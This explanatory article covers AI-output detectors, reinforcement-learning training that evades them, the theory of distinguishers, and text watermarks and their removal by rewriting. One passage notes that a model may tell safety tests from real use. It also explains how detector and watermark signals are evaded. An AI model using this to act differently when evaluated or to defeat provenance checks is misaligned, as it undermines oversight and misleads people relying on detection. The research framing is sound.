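# When detectable differences between AI and human output become training targets

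## What it means to detect AI output and to train against a detector

AI detectors are programs that estimate whether a text or an image came from a generative AI model or from a person. They can work only if AI output has a signature, meaning some measurable difference from human output. But a working detector also provides a score that developers can train a model to improve, so a signature should not last long once somebody can measure it. Nicks, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Model Detectors Are Easily Optimized Against* that any new detector can become the next training target, so robust detection of machine text "may be unsolvable in practical settings". Whether they are right depends largely on what counts as removing a signature.

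### What a detector computes

A detector takes a sample and returns a score, with higher scores for more AI-like samples. Some detectors are neural networks trained on labelled examples. OpenAI built one of these, its RoBERTa-large detector, in 2019 to distinguish human text from the output of GPT-2, an early language model. Other detectors need no training. They use a language model to measure how probable each word in the text is, since a model's own output tends to be more probable under that model. DetectGPT refines this idea by rewording the passage slightly and measuring how far its probability drops. The drop is large for machine text and very small for human text.

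To turn the score into a verdict, someone chooses a threshold and flags everything above it. The false positive rate is the share of human samples that the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of AI samples that it misses. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. *Modeling the Attack* (2025), a study of detectors under deliberate evasion, points out that in schools a false positive is usually the worse mistake. False positives aren't rare, either. Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, cite a test in which a detector flagged up to 8% of genuine research abstracts.

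Researchers mostly report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that covers all thresholds. It is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI sample a higher score than a randomly chosen human sample. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5.

AUROC can overstate how useful a detector is in practice. Nicks and colleagues trained a small chat model to write creative essays that the commercial detector Originality would score as human. After one round of training, the detector's AUROC had fallen from 0.94 to 0.85, which still seems decent. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of human essays, the share of AI essays it caught had fallen from 89% to 32%. The difference between those two flagging rates, which theorists call the detector's advantage, fell from 88 percentage points to 31. A school that wants to avoid false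 accusations has to use a threshold like that one, and even 1% may be too many, since Nicks and colleagues note that Vanderbilt University switched its detector off because of false positives at that rate.

It is also somewhat unclear what detectors are supposed to detect. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues, 2026) separates definitions of AI text based on who produced a passage from those based on whether it resembles human writing. If a model repeats a human sentence word for word from its training data, the sentence is AI text by origin and human text by resemblance. Training can change the characteristics of a model's text but not its origin, and a detector that examines only the finished text has to rely on those characteristics.

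Some signatures of AI output are stylistic habits that readers notice without any software, such as overusing a particular word or the dash. The dash is now so well known as a sign of AI writing that *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), a mathematical paper on a different subject, includes a footnote stating that all its dashes are human-made.

To test a model's safety, evaluators put it in an invented situation and see how it behaves, but some detail may reveal that the situation is a test. The model is then the detector, and it may be able to distinguish testing from real use. The evaluators want to remove that difference, and they can revise their tests to score better on a measure of realism, much as a developer can train a model against a detector.

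### How a score becomes a training signal

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, so that some score goes up or down. When an image generator and a detector are both neural networks, these adjustments can be calculated directly from the detector. Calculus shows how a slight change in each pixel would affect the detector's score, and from there how a slight change in each of the generator's internal numbers would affect it. These effects make up the gradient, and each training step changes the generator's numbers slightly along it. Generative adversarial networks learn this way, with a detector that trains alongside the generator.

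That approach doesn't work for text, because a language model emits tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and "cat" can't be moved a hundredth of the way towards "dog". Nicks and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes samples, the detector scores them, and training makes samples like the high-scoring ones more likely. This method needs only the detector's scores, so it also works on commercial detectors whose inner workings are secret.

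Language model developers can train against a detector using methods they already have. They start from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of a large corpus. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, in large part by fitting a reward model to people's preferences between answers and training the language model to score well on it. Developers can replace the reward model with a detector and keep the rest of the procedure the same.

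The quantity that training maximises is, on average over prompts and answers,

reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

The reward here is the detector's "human" score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. To compute it, one takes text that the trained model writes, divides its probability under the trained model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the starting model. Developers include this penalty because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, these methods are powerful enough to move a model too far from the strong general model it started as.

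Nicks and colleagues trained Llama-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, against the RoBERTa-large detector at three settings of β, which controls how strongly training penalizes drift from the original model. The detector's AUROC was 0.84 on the untrained model and fell to 0.71 at the highest β, 0.62 at the middle one and 0.28 at the lowest. They also had GPT-4 compare the trained model's text with the original model's for fluency and coherence, and it preferred the trained model's 54.6%, 52.1% and 41.1% of the time. By GPT-4's judgment, mild evasion didn't make the text worse, though human raters leaned slightly toward the original, and heavy evasion clearly did. Against another detector, GPTZero, training at the lowest β ruined the text. One sample began as a neuroscience abstract and switched to British Army battalions at Singapore within its first sentence.

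### Over-optimisation

Training a model hard against a detector is a case of over-optimisation, the machine-learning version of Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A detector is a proxy for whether text reads as if a person wrote it. The two agree only roughly, and mostly on the kinds of text the detector's makers had in mind, so hard training on the proxy steers the model toward the texts where they disagree.

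Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for reward models. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model play the part of the true standard, fitted other reward models to its verdicts, and optimised language models against these imitations. The score on the imitation kept climbing. The true score rose, peaked and then fell. In the simplest version, where the language model writes many answers and the imitation picks the best, the true gain followed the curve

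gain = d(a − bd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model and a and b are constants that depend on the imitation. The gain peaks at d = a/2b. At twice that distance it is back to zero, and the model is no better by the true standard than before anyone trained it.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty didn't prevent this. It only stopped the model earlier on the same path, which helps if the model stops near the peak but doesn't raise the peak. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In a later mathematical model by Aouad and colleagues, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted drift, measured as KL divergence, and M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. Once K passes log M, more drift adds no further gain. Because this limit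 is logarithmic, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only about doubles the drift worth allowing.

Both studies are about reward models, so their constants can't be assumed to hold for detectors. But Gao and colleagues explicitly include discriminators, the detectors that are trained alongside a generator, among the proxies prone to over-optimisation, and the general lesson applies to detectors too. A steep fall in a detector's score is weak evidence that the text has come closer to human writing, and past some point it may be evidence that it has moved further away.

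### The CAPTCHA argument

The idea that breaking a test can be a kind of progress predates today's language models. *CAPTCHA*, a 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, set out the theory of automated tests that most people pass and current programs fail. Yahoo was already using one, which asked people to read a distorted word before opening a free email account. A 1999 Slashdot poll on the best graduate school in computer science showed why such tests were needed. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools, which each finished with more than 21,000 votes, while no other school reached 1,000.

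Von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA as a test that meets two conditions. A large share of people must pass it with high probability, and any program that passes more often than some low limit must be convertible into a solution to an AI problem that researchers in the field agree is hard. They called this a win-win situation, because either programs keep failing and the test separates people from machines, or a program passes and its author has solved a hard AI problem.

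They also did not allow a test to depend on secrecy, so the attacker may know exactly how it works, apart from the random choices made in each run. For example, a test could require judging whether paragraphs make sense, with some taken from a secret book and others from a text generator. It would not qualify, because a program with a copy of the book could do well without any advance in AI.

This argument applies less well to AI detectors because it depends entirely on the conversion condition, which ordinary detectors don't meet. Nobody has shown that a model must learn to write as people do to get a human score from RoBERTa-large, and the abstract that drifted to Singapore suggests that it doesn't have to. A model could therefore beat a detector without solving the underlying problem, which the definition of a CAPTCHA rules out.

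### Three readings of "erased"

If a detector's AUROC drops after training, a claim that the signature has been erased may mean only that this detector's score fell, that a whole class of detectors now fails, or that AI and human output have the same distribution, so there is no difference left to detect.

Even for a single detector, a lower AUROC does not always mean better evasion. Suppose higher scores mean "more likely AI", and a detector scores two human texts at 0.6 and 0.8 and five AI texts at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. The AI text has the higher score in only one of the ten possible pairs of a human and an AI text (0.7 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.1. But a reversed rule that flags every text scoring *below* 0.5 catches four of the five AI texts and flags no human texts, and reversing the scores gives an AUROC of 0.9. The AI texts can now be detected because most of them score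 as too human.

The same arithmetic changes how the Llama-2 results should be read. Reversing the detector turns an AUROC of 0.28 into 0.72, so the more lightly trained model, with an AUROC of 0.62, is harder to detect if the examiner checks the detector's direction.

A detector can rate AI images as more real than photographs even when nobody has trained against it. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, audited a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how much the image's representation in a vision network changes, on the assumption that real photographs change less. With strong noise, images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 changed far less than photographs did, and the AUROC was 0.15. Reversing the scores would raise it to 0.85, but whoever runs the detector has to know when to reverse them. With weaker noise, the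 same detector had an AUROC of 0.93 on images from another generator, BigGAN, and 0.41 on those from Stable Diffusion 1.5, so reversing the scores would improve the result for one generator and worsen it for the other.

Even an AUROC of exactly 0.5 does not prove that a detector's scores cannot separate AI text from human text. If half the human texts score 0.1, the other half score 0.9 and every AI text scores 0.5, the AUROC is 0.5, but a rule that flags only scores near 0.5 classifies every text correctly.

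A claim that a whole class of detectors fails must specify the class. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give a suitable definition. Two distributions of text are indistinguishable, up to a tolerance ε, if every test below a given size has an advantage between −ε and +ε. The lower bound rules out tests that are wrong often enough to become useful detectors when their verdicts are reversed. The definition also covers tests of that size that somebody might build later, after studying the new output. Training has removed a signature, relative to that class, if the output meets this standard. It has only displaced the signature if the detector used in training fails but another one, or the same one retrained, still finds a difference. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors Still Have a Distinct Style*,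 contend that Nicks and colleagues only displaced the signature, since measures of writing style still worked after that kind of training.

If AI and human output had identical distributions, no detector of any size could tell them apart. This is a much stronger condition than the failure of every detector in a particular class. For example, a good pseudorandom number generator passes every efficient test for randomness, although it can produce only a tiny fraction of the sequences that coin flips can. No experiment with detectors could establish that two distributions are identical, because an experimenter can run only some of the possible tests. Geng and Poibeau expect the gap between human and AI text to keep narrowing but never quite close.

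## What theory says: any usable test can improve the model it tests

No experiment can show that two distributions are identical, but in one idealised setting, training against a detector provably makes them so. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared it to a contest between counterfeiters and police. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that a sample x is real. Training raises the following quantity when it adjusts the discriminator, and lowers it when it adjusts the generator:

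V = average of log D(x) over real samples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated samples.

Suppose the generator stays fixed for a moment. Write p(x) for the probability of x among real samples and q(x) for its probability among generated ones. The sample x then contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V, which is largest when

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

The best possible discriminator therefore returns 0.5 wherever the two probabilities agree. With this discriminator, V equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences of the two distributions from their even mixture. This divergence is zero only when the distributions are the same, so a generator trained against the best discriminator can minimize V only by reproducing the real distribution exactly.

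The best discriminator also provides all the information needed to correct the generator. D(x)/(1 − D(x)) equals p(x)/q(x), so multiplying the generator's probability for each sample x by that ratio turns its distribution, q, into the human distribution, p.

The proof makes the strong assumptions that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that training can change the generator's distribution directly. In practice, training can only adjust a network's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that the proof's guarantee does not extend to neural networks, and it still doesn't. A recent survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that the usual conditions for global convergence fail when the generator and discriminator are both neural networks.

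### What an imperfect distinguisher is worth

Real detectors are far from optimal, so it matters more how a mediocre one can improve the model it tests. Cao and Vempala answer this for language models. Their distinguisher reads the opening of a real training document and the next k tokens, which are either the real ones or the model's continuation. It returns 1 if those tokens look wrong and 0 if they don't. Its advantage α is how much more often it returns 1 on the model's continuations than on the real tokens, averaged over documents and positions.

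Their boosting lemma turns any such distinguisher into a better model. Multiply the model's probability for every flagged block of k tokens by e^(−α), and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. If documents are n tokens long, the KL divergence between the training distribution and the model falls by at least

α²n / 4k.

Blocks that start at neighbouring positions overlap, so the construction can't reweight all of them at once. Cao and Vempala divide the blocks into k groups, with no overlap within a group, and reweight only the group on which the distinguisher does best. That group has about n/k blocks, which is why k appears in the formula.

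The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the post-training penalty because it averages over real documents rather than text the model writes.

Ordinary pretraining makes it unnecessary to find the distinguisher before applying the lemma. The next-token loss measures how improbable each actual next token is under the model, on average. Multiplied by n, it equals the KL divergence plus a constant that depends only on the training text, so lowering the loss also lowers the divergence. If a distinguisher with advantage α exists, the loss can be lowered by at least α²/4k per token.

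Suppose making a model slightly larger would lower its loss by at most ε²/4k. Then no distinguisher within the size limit can have an advantage above ε, because building it into the model would give a slightly larger model with a loss lower by more than ε²/4k. Minimising the loss therefore defeats every distinguisher up to that size, including ones nobody has thought of.

The loss can't keep falling by ε²/4k with every increase in model size, because it can't go below zero. A model that guesses uniformly has a loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a window k of 100 tokens and an ε of 0.1, the loss can therefore fall by that amount at most about 430,000 times. Cao and Vempala pick a model size at random from ten times that many sizes and compare it with the next size up. With a probability of at least 90%, the loss barely improves between the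 two, and the smaller model is then indistinguishable in the required sense. The required model size grows polynomially with k, 1/ε and the size of the distinguishers, and doesn't depend on document length.

### Where the argument comes from

Cryptographers had a version of this argument long before large language models existed. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. Stanford's lecture notes *Pseudo-Random Number Generators* require that string to pass every statistical test that runs within a time limit. Nobody can check every test, but Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that it is enough to check whether the next bit can be predicted from the bits before it. If any efficient test can tell the generator's k-bit strings from coin flips, some efficient predictor can guess the next bit better than chance.

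The standard proof swaps the generator's bits for coin flips one at a time. If the test distinguishes the original bits from the coin flips with advantage A, at least one of the k swaps must contribute at least A/k, and the bit swapped there is partly predictable. Cao and Vempala replace the coin flips with an arbitrary training distribution and the successful prediction with a reduction in loss.

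*Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution* (Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan, 2009) supplied the step-by-step correction. The goal is a simple function, the simulator, that no test in a given family can distinguish from a complicated target function. In the simplest version of the proof, the simulator starts at zero. Whenever some test shows a gap larger than ε between the target and the simulator, ε times that test is added to the simulator. Each addition lowers the mean squared error by at least 2ε² because it moves the simulator toward the target, and raises it by at most ε² because of its own size, so the error falls by at least ε² overall. The error starts at 1 or less, so the process stops after at most 1/ε² additions. For ε = 0.1, that is at most 100 additions, even if the family contains billions of tests.

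The finished simulator can still be wrong on many inputs, as long as no test in the family can use those errors to distinguish it from the target. It also has to be somewhat larger than the tests it fools. Trevisan and colleagues prove that for some targets, every simulator of a given size can be distinguished from the target by a test that is only polynomially larger. *Supersimulators* (2025) partly avoids this problem by letting the size limit depend on the target, which makes it possible to build simulators that fool even polynomially larger tests.

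This makes the relative size of the detector and the model important in AI detection. RoBERTa-large has about 355 million parameters, roughly a twentieth as many as the Llama-2 model that Nicks and colleagues trained against it. The theorems use a different measure of size, but it is easier for a large model to pass a small detector than a large one.

### A word that is too common

Suppose a word appears in 1% of human documents and 10% of a model's documents, and the distinguisher returns 1 whenever a document contains the word. To simplify the arithmetic, assume each document is a single token, so n and k are both 1. The advantage is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

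The lemma's update multiplies the probability of every document containing the word by e^(−0.09), or about 0.914. After rescaling, the word appears in about 9.2% of the model's documents. The KL divergence falls from about 0.071 to 0.064, and this drop is nearly four times the guaranteed reduction of 0.002. The advantage is now 0.082, so the next step is a little smaller, and later steps keep shrinking as the gap closes. The share of documents containing the word falls to 2% after about 60 rounds and to 1.1% after about 230.

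The ideal discriminator would make the model match the human frequencies in one step. Its output D is 0.01/0.11, or about 0.09, for documents with the word and about 0.52 for the rest, so D/(1 − D) is 0.1 and 1.1, respectively. Multiplying the model's 10% and 90% by these ratios gives 1% and 99%.

The same formula describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The distribution that maximises reward − β × KL is the starting distribution multiplied by e^(reward/β) and rescaled. If the reward is 1 for a document without the word and 0 for a document with it, this multiplies the odds that a document contains the word by e^(−1/β). A β of about 11 reproduces the lemma's first step, and a β of about 0.42 reduces the share of documents with the word to 1%.

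With β at 0.1, however, the word appears in about five documents per million, far fewer than in human writing. The lemma's procedure avoids this overshoot because it remeasures the advantage before each step and stops when none is left. Reinforcement learning against a fixed detector has no such stopping point, since a document without the word always gets a higher reward. The resulting avoidance is also detectable, since only about 0.7% of human authors would produce 500 documents without the word, if each document is an independent draw. A similar overshoot across many features would explain the AUROC of 0.28 that Nicks and colleagues found at their lowest β.

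Correcting one signature can also create another. Suppose that 10% of human documents and 10% of the model's documents cite a source, but the model puts nearly all its citations in documents containing the overused word. Cutting the word's rate to 1% then cuts the citation rate to about 1% too, so a detector that counts citations, previously useless, can now help tell the model's documents from human ones. The KL divergence still falls by 0.071, because the lemma guarantees that the total divergence falls, but not that every distinguisher becomes less effective. Since one round of training can replace one signature with another, removing them takes repeated rounds with new distinguishers. In this example, a second round with the citation counter as the distinguisher would lower the divergence further.

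### How well any detector can do

As a model's output approaches human writing, even the best possible detector becomes less able to tell the two apart. Its performance is limited by the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. At any threshold, the share of AI texts that a detector catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV.

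Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC. Adding up the best possible catch rate over all false positive rates gives

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the TV is 0.2, a detector can reach an AUROC of at most 0.68, and at a false positive rate of 1% it can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate requires a TV of at least 0.89, which means AI and human texts would have to overlap very little.

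The bound also means that a detector's advantage sets a minimum for the TV. Originality had an advantage of 88 points on essays from Nicks and colleagues' untrained chat model, so the TV between those essays and the human ones was at least about 0.88. After training, the advantage fell to 31 points, which shows only that the TV was still at least 0.31. It may not have fallen at all.

Sadasivan and colleagues' pessimism about detection also depends on the assumption that better models have a smaller TV from human text. As evidence, they calculated TV exactly in a toy language of three-token sequences and found that larger networks came closer to the true distribution. For real text, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and compared the output of the four sizes of GPT-2 with the web text the models were meant to imitate. The estimated TV fell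 as the models grew.

The second result is weaker than it looks. Merging tokens into groups can only hide differences, so the TV between the simplified texts can be small even when the TV between the originals is large. GPT-2 was also a base model, so results from it can't show how close a chat assistant comes to human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is difficult to analyze precisely.

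### Many samples from one source

The AUROC bound applies to a single sample. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that a detector often has more than one. For example, someone checking whether a social media account is a bot can collect hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent, the TV between a human collection and a machine collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows, unless the two distributions are identical. The number of samples required grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the distance for a single sample, so halving that distance means the detector needs about four times as many samples.

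Flagging each document that contains the overused word catches 10% of AI documents and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, which is nearly useless. In 100 documents from the same source, a human author uses the word in one on average, and the model uses it in ten. Flagging any source that uses the word in five or more of those documents catches about 98% of AI sources and wrongly flags about 0.3% of human ones.

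Both results are correct, and a survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), presents them together. Which one matters depends on the setting. A teacher with one essay is close to the single-sample case, although a long essay gives a detector more evidence than a short one. The best detector in Chakraborty and colleagues' proof compares the text's exact probability under the model with its probability under the human distribution, which nobody knows. Their theorem shows that the information needed for detection exists, but it doesn't provide a practical way to extract it.

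Developers can also train against a detector that needs many samples. The swapping argument behind Yao's theorem works for documents as well as bits, so if a detector has an advantage of 97 points on collections of 100 independent documents, some test on single documents must have an advantage of at least about 1 point. Developers could train against that test, but the guaranteed improvement is proportional to the square of the advantage, so small differences spread over a large body of text are slow to train away as well as hard to notice. A 1-point advantage guarantees an improvement 81 times smaller than the 9-point advantage in the word example does.

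### Fooling a discriminator with a short list

A generator can fool its discriminator while producing only a tiny part of what it should. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that if a generator has memorised a list of about s/ε² real samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, a discriminator with s parameters can't tell the list from the full distribution with an advantage above ε. This is because a network of limited size can compute only a limited variety of functions, and once the list is long enough, all those functions have nearly the same average on the list as on the full distribution.

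For a discriminator with a million parameters and an ε of 0.1, a list of very roughly 100 million images would be enough, which is a tiny fraction of all possible photographs. Showing the discriminator more real images doesn't help, because its capacity is the limit. Measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, however, the generator does badly. Arora and colleagues show that for a simple bell-shaped target in many dimensions, the divergence between the target and the list is log 2, the largest possible value. Trevisan and colleagues had made a similar observation about circuits in 2009, crediting it to Elad Verbin.

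Checking a sample for duplicates easily reveals the list. Among 12,000 images drawn at random from a list of 100 million, there is about an even chance that two are identical, whereas a sample of real photographs almost never contains duplicates. The discriminator can't detect duplicates because it processes images one at a time.

A family of discriminators can separate any two different distributions if weighted sums of its members can approximate every bounded continuous function, according to *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017). But the paper's guarantee that success on the training samples carries over to new ones holds only if the family is small enough. *Distribution Approximation and Statistical Estimation Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) reviews examples where some generator can reproduce the data exactly. In those cases, a good score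 against the discriminators implies that the generator's distribution is close to the data's.

Next-token training is much less exposed to this problem. A language model that could write only the documents on a fixed list would give every other document a probability of zero, so its loss on new text would be infinite. A detector used in reinforcement learning scores only what the model writes, so it doesn't penalize the model for what it leaves out. The KL penalty provides only limited protection. A model that keeps a random half of its possible answers incurs a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69, before multiplying by β. Keeping one answer in a thousand raises the penalty to about 6.9. Training can thus improve a detector's score by narrowing the model's output, and a detector that reads one text at a time may not detect the loss of variety.

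### What the guarantees leave open

Sometimes a test is easy to run, but correcting the model to pass it is practically impossible. Cao and Vempala give the example of documents that state a large number and then list its prime factors. A distinguisher can check the answer by multiplying the factors. A program that writes the whole document at once can also do so easily, by choosing the primes first and multiplying them. But a language model writes from left to right, so it has to factor a number it has already written, and cryptographers assume that no efficient method exists for this. Under that assumption, Cao and Vempala show that for long enough numbers, the output of any ordinary language model has a TV of at least 0.99 from the correct documents.

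This example doesn't contradict their main theorem, because the theorem keeps the model's size small but lets its running time grow enormously. The improved model considers every possible k-token continuation before it writes each token, so the time grows exponentially with k. For a detector that reads a 1,000-token essay as a whole, k would have to be 1,000, and no computer could run the construction. Cao and Vempala point out that more structured text may allow shortcuts. A difference in the frequency of a single word is probably among the easier ones to train away, while a subtle inconsistency between the first and last pages of an argument may be much harder.

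The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for a given model size, measured on the training distribution. Developers use gradient descent on a finite collection of documents, which does not guarantee that minimum, and Cao and Vempala leave open how many documents would be enough. They prove the result for recurrent neural networks, whereas most current language models are transformers.

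Even if all of this worked perfectly, the model would be guaranteed to match only its training distribution. A model that matches a large sample of the web need not match the essays of one school's students, who write on particular subjects at a particular age. A detector that compares those essays with a chat assistant's answers may find differences that next-token training would not be expected to remove.

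Post-training adds another gap because it replaces the next-token loss with a reward. The reweighting formula that removes a signature can also add one. Suppose pretraining has brought the overused word down to the human rate of 1%, and the reward model then scores documents containing it 2.4β higher. The distribution that maximises the new objective uses the word in 10% of its documents.

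## Watermarks: signatures that need a secret key

Developers can also add a signature on purpose. A text watermark is a pattern in a model's word choices that a short program can find if it has a secret number, called the key. Training a model against a detector requires the detector's scores, and a watermark's key holder can keep those private.

### How the key affects the choice of words

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a random number determines which one it writes. With watermarking, the sampling program generates that number by feeding a secret key and the last few tokens into a pseudorandom function. The numbers look random to everyone else, but the key holder can recompute them from the text.

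Some watermarks use these numbers to bias the choice of token. In the red–green watermark, proposed by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, the program divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half at each step and raises the probability of every green token. The key holder recomputes the halves and counts the green tokens, which make up about half of human text and noticeably more than half of marked text. The drawback is that the watermark changes the model's word choices.

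Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal avoids this drawback by using the key to choose each token. The key gives each candidate token a pseudorandom number u between 0 and 1, and the program writes the token with the largest u^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. Averaged over all keys, every token still comes up with probability p. But the chosen tokens tend to have a high u, so the key holder can check for the watermark by adding up −log(1 − u) over the text. That term averages 1 per token in unmarked text, and 1.5 in marked text wherever the model chose between two equally likely tokens.

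SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, uses a knockout tournament to tie the choice of each token to the key. The key and the last four tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary, with new scores for each round. The program draws candidates from the model's probabilities, pairs them at random and keeps the higher-scoring one of each pair, breaking ties at random. The last candidate left is the next token. Three rounds need eight candidates. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, for which there is a faster method of calculation.

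Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the two words are equally likely and the tournament has one round. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, the program writes "overcast" unless both candidates drawn are "grey", so "overcast" has a 75% probability. That probability falls to 25% if the scores are reversed and is 50% if they are equal. It averages 50% over many contexts, so a reader notices nothing. But the chosen word scores 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in text written without the key.

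To test a text, the key holder recomputes the scores and averages them, without running the language model. If a text has 200 tokens, each an even choice like this one, a rule that flags texts with at least 117 scores of 1 catches about 89% of marked texts and wrongly flags about 1% of unmarked ones. If only one token in four is an even choice and the model is certain of the rest, the same rule catches about 7%, and the text would have to be 16 times as long to restore the original catch rate. Extra rounds help, though each adds less evidence than the one before. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more certain of their next token and that training on human feedback can have the same effect, so both can weaken the watermark.

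### Watermarks in use

Google tested SynthID-Text on Gemini users before adopting it, sending a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%, differences small enough to be due to chance. This is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers worse, but much weaker evidence that nobody could find it, since users were rating answers and not looking for a pattern.

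Gemini's consumer products have carried the watermark since 2024. Anthropic chose a version of it for Claude models released after August 2, 2026, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that users can't switch it off. OpenAI developed its own watermark, textGrain, which builds on Aaronson's coupling. Aaronson's scheme always produces the same token when the context and probabilities are the same, which can make text repetitive. textGrain restores some ordinary randomness, but *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) reports that this weakens the signal for the key holder.

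Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable format. The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026 for new systems. For systems already on the EU market, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) gives the date as December 2.

A negative test is not evidence that a person wrote the text, because other companies' models use other keys and many models have no watermark. Anyone running an open-weight model can also skip the marking step, because the sampling program, not the weights, adds the watermark.

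### What outsiders can find without the key

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, showed how to build a watermark that outsiders can't detect. In their definition, an outsider may send the model as many prompts as time allows, choosing each one after reading the previous answers, and then guesses whether the watermark is on. An outsider with realistic computing power does only negligibly better than chance, meaning that the advantage shrinks faster than any inverse power of the key length as the key grows. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An outsider who could detect the watermark could also tell a pseudorandom function from a truly random one, which is infeasible under that assumption.

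This also means that an outsider can't train a detector that works. If a neural network could learn to tell marked from unmarked text using millions of samples of each, the whole procedure, training included, would be an efficient way to detect the watermark, which the theorem rules out. Any detector an outsider can build therefore gives marked and unmarked text almost the same average score. Rewarding a model for a better score would weaken the watermark only by accident, for example by making the model's word choices more predictable.

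A small distinguisher does exist, since the key holder's test with the key written into it is a very short program. But a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, so nobody can find that program by trying them all. Ordinary pretraining doesn't remove the watermark either, though Cao and Vempala's theorem might suggest that it would. The next-token loss depends on the model's probabilities, and the sampling program adds the watermark afterwards, when it picks a token. So Nicks and colleagues' claim that any new detector can become a training target holds only for detectors whose scores the trainer can get.

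The theorem compares marked output with unmarked output from the same model, and neither has to resemble human writing. If the model overuses a word, a detector that counts the word works with or without the watermark, and developers can train the model out of that habit without removing the watermark. Anthropic makes a similar distinction between its watermark and commercial detectors such as Pangram, which look for habits like overusing "quietly".

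SynthID-Text as deployed has a weaker guarantee. Averaged over keys, any single response has the same distribution as the unmarked model's. But if the key stays the same across responses, the same words always score 1 after the same four tokens. Someone who collected many continuations of one context could find "overcast" in 75% of them, compared with 50% for the unmarked model. Dathathri and colleagues list "stealing", in which outsiders work out part of the keyed rule from the output, among the known weaknesses of such watermarks.

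Christ, Gunn and Zamir avoid the problem by seeding the function with a stretch of the response so long that it practically never recurs. This makes the watermark more fragile, because an edit to that stretch destroys all the evidence that depends on it. With a four-token window, by contrast, replacing one token affects the scores of at most five tokens.

### Rewriting as a way around the key

A watermark that nobody can find may still be easy to remove. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, while light editing probably leaves some of it. With a four-token window, replacing a quarter of the tokens at random leaves 0.75^5, or about 24%, of the scores intact. In the 200-token example, this would cut the catch rate from 89% to about 7%. OpenAI's watermark weakens similarly. With a target of 1% false positives, its detector catches about 80% of unedited 200-token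 passages, but 17% after a quarter of the words have changed, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that a better design can't fully solve this. It calls a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can erase it without making the text significantly worse, and it proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can tell whether an altered text is still as good an answer to the prompt. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality and can eventually lead from one good answer to practically any other.

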